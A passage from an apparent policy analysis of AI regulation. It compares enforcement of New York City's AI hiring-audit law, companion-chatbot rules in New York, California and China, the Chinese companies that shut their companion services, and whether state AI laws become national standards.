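Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The share among all employers may be even lower than 5%, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits. However, the students may have missed some notices, because they could not see those that employers send only to applicants.

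The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers can use the same software, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, confirms that a company can stay outside the law by making sure that human managers play the main part in the decision.

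Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*. When an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it. The 18 audits that the students found are therefore consistent with both high and low compliance. If 5% of the 391 employers (about 20) used a tool that the law covers, the compliance rate would be 90%. If 30% (about 117) used one, the rate would be 15%.

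Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That employer complied, and candidates there no longer face an unaudited tool, but this would not appear in a count of audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise reported that the law had made some employers wary of the tools.

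The results in the audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market would do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a lawsuit that costs the employer far more.

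Little had improved a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit report public by early November 2024 and found 44. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one.

### The city's inspectors and the state's auditors

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who can audit city agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

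The city's agency mostly waited for complaints. When the state's auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

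The 17 are only potential cases, and employers might have good explanations for some of them. Both reviews started with audits that companies had posted, so neither could detect an employer that used a biased tool without posting an audit.

The gap between 1 and 17 looks like the gaps between official and independent figures in China's pollution data. But the city's inspectors had no obvious career reason to hide violations. They seem to have lacked procedure and expertise, so an agency can report far too few problems without anyone cheating. The American system added a second authority that could inspect the agency's files and publish what it found. After 29 months of poor enforcement, the agency accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

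### Companion chatbots in New York, California and China

A companion chatbot plays a friend, lover or relative and is meant to keep the relationship going for months. The United States and China both regulate these chatbots, so the two countries can be compared more closely on them than on frontier models.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public draft | Early 2025 | January 2025 | December 2025 |
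| Legal force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Talk of suicide | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Follow a published protocol and refer the user to crisis services | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is in danger |
| Reminders | Every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
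| Minors | No separate rules | No sexually explicit images or encouragement of sexual conduct | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; limits on time and spending |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue | Officials can fine up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) or suspend the service |

The states acted first, with New York's law taking effect 252 days before China's rules and California's 195 days before. The European Commission did not propose comparable rules for minors until 17 September 2026. This fits the earlier prediction that some American state would often act before any national authority. China was faster once it had started, taking under seven months from draft to entry into force, while New York and California took ten or eleven.

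Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a series of AI bills that Newsom signed or vetoed in October 2025. He signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. Eleven months later, when California's rules had been in force for eight months, he strengthened them by signing SB 1119. It requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue the operator.

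China made its changes before anybody had to comply. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the December draft with the final text of April:

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All "human-like" AI | Only services with continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tutoring and work tools |
| User at risk of suicide | A person has to take over the conversation | The provider has to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
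| Minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes for different ages, parental consent under 14, and a ban on virtual partners and relatives |

A central regulator can evidently correct a rule before it does damage if it publishes a draft and listens to comments. Narrowing the scope probably was a correction, since the draft could have covered a homework tutor with a friendly tone. The change on suicide is harder to judge. If a service has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 raises an alarm, staff would have to take over from the AI in 1,000 conversations a day. A large company could afford that, and a trained person might help more than a message to a parent. Concordia AI notes that the CAC dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to carry out at scale, but that doesn't show the requirements wouldn't have worked.

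### The day the companions disappeared

According to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), Alibaba's Qianwen shut its companion service as soon as the Chinese rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting the data. Users mourned characters they had talked to for years, some modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

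Roeingh counts the shutdowns as enforcement, but the companies seem to have acted before officials had penalized anyone, so the shutdowns are better evidence of quick compliance. The companies also overreacted, since the rules forbid virtual partners only for minors and allow them for adults with safeguards. For a company whose main product is a general assistant, closing the feature was apparently easier than checking ages and watching for dependence. The power to suspend a whole app probably explains this caution, since the fines can't: 200,000 yuan is trivial for Alibaba.

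If the rules are too strict for lonely adults, the mistake affected much of the country within days. No neighbouring province has a different rule, so those adults can only look for another app.

The ban on virtual partners for minors may be weaker than it looks. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify a user's age. The minors' mode can depend on users saying they are minors, and a teenager can get past an identity check with someone else's ID. SB 243's strictest duties similarly apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. No known independent test has measured how many minors still get a virtual partner under either set of rules. Researchers could test this in both places by having adults pose as 13-year-olds and recording what the chatbots offer.

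### How far a state law reaches

California and New York together have about 59 million residents, roughly a sixth of the US population. If companies followed the two states' chatbot laws only in those states, the rest of the country would not benefit, whereas China's rules cover every user in the country as soon as they take effect.

Companies may apply a state's rules everywhere, though. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard of California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also says the three laws could become a de facto national standard, but warns that the federal government may challenge some state laws. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed reaching a national standard through state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's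 *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

Whether a rule spreads this way depends on how easily a company can treat one state differently. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it would gain little from managing the risks well only for Californians. Anyone in Texas can also read the framework that SB 53 makes the developer publish. A chatbot company, by contrast, can check where a user is and show the three-hour reminder only in New York. Some companies do make such distinctions, like the employer that stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but not elsewhere.
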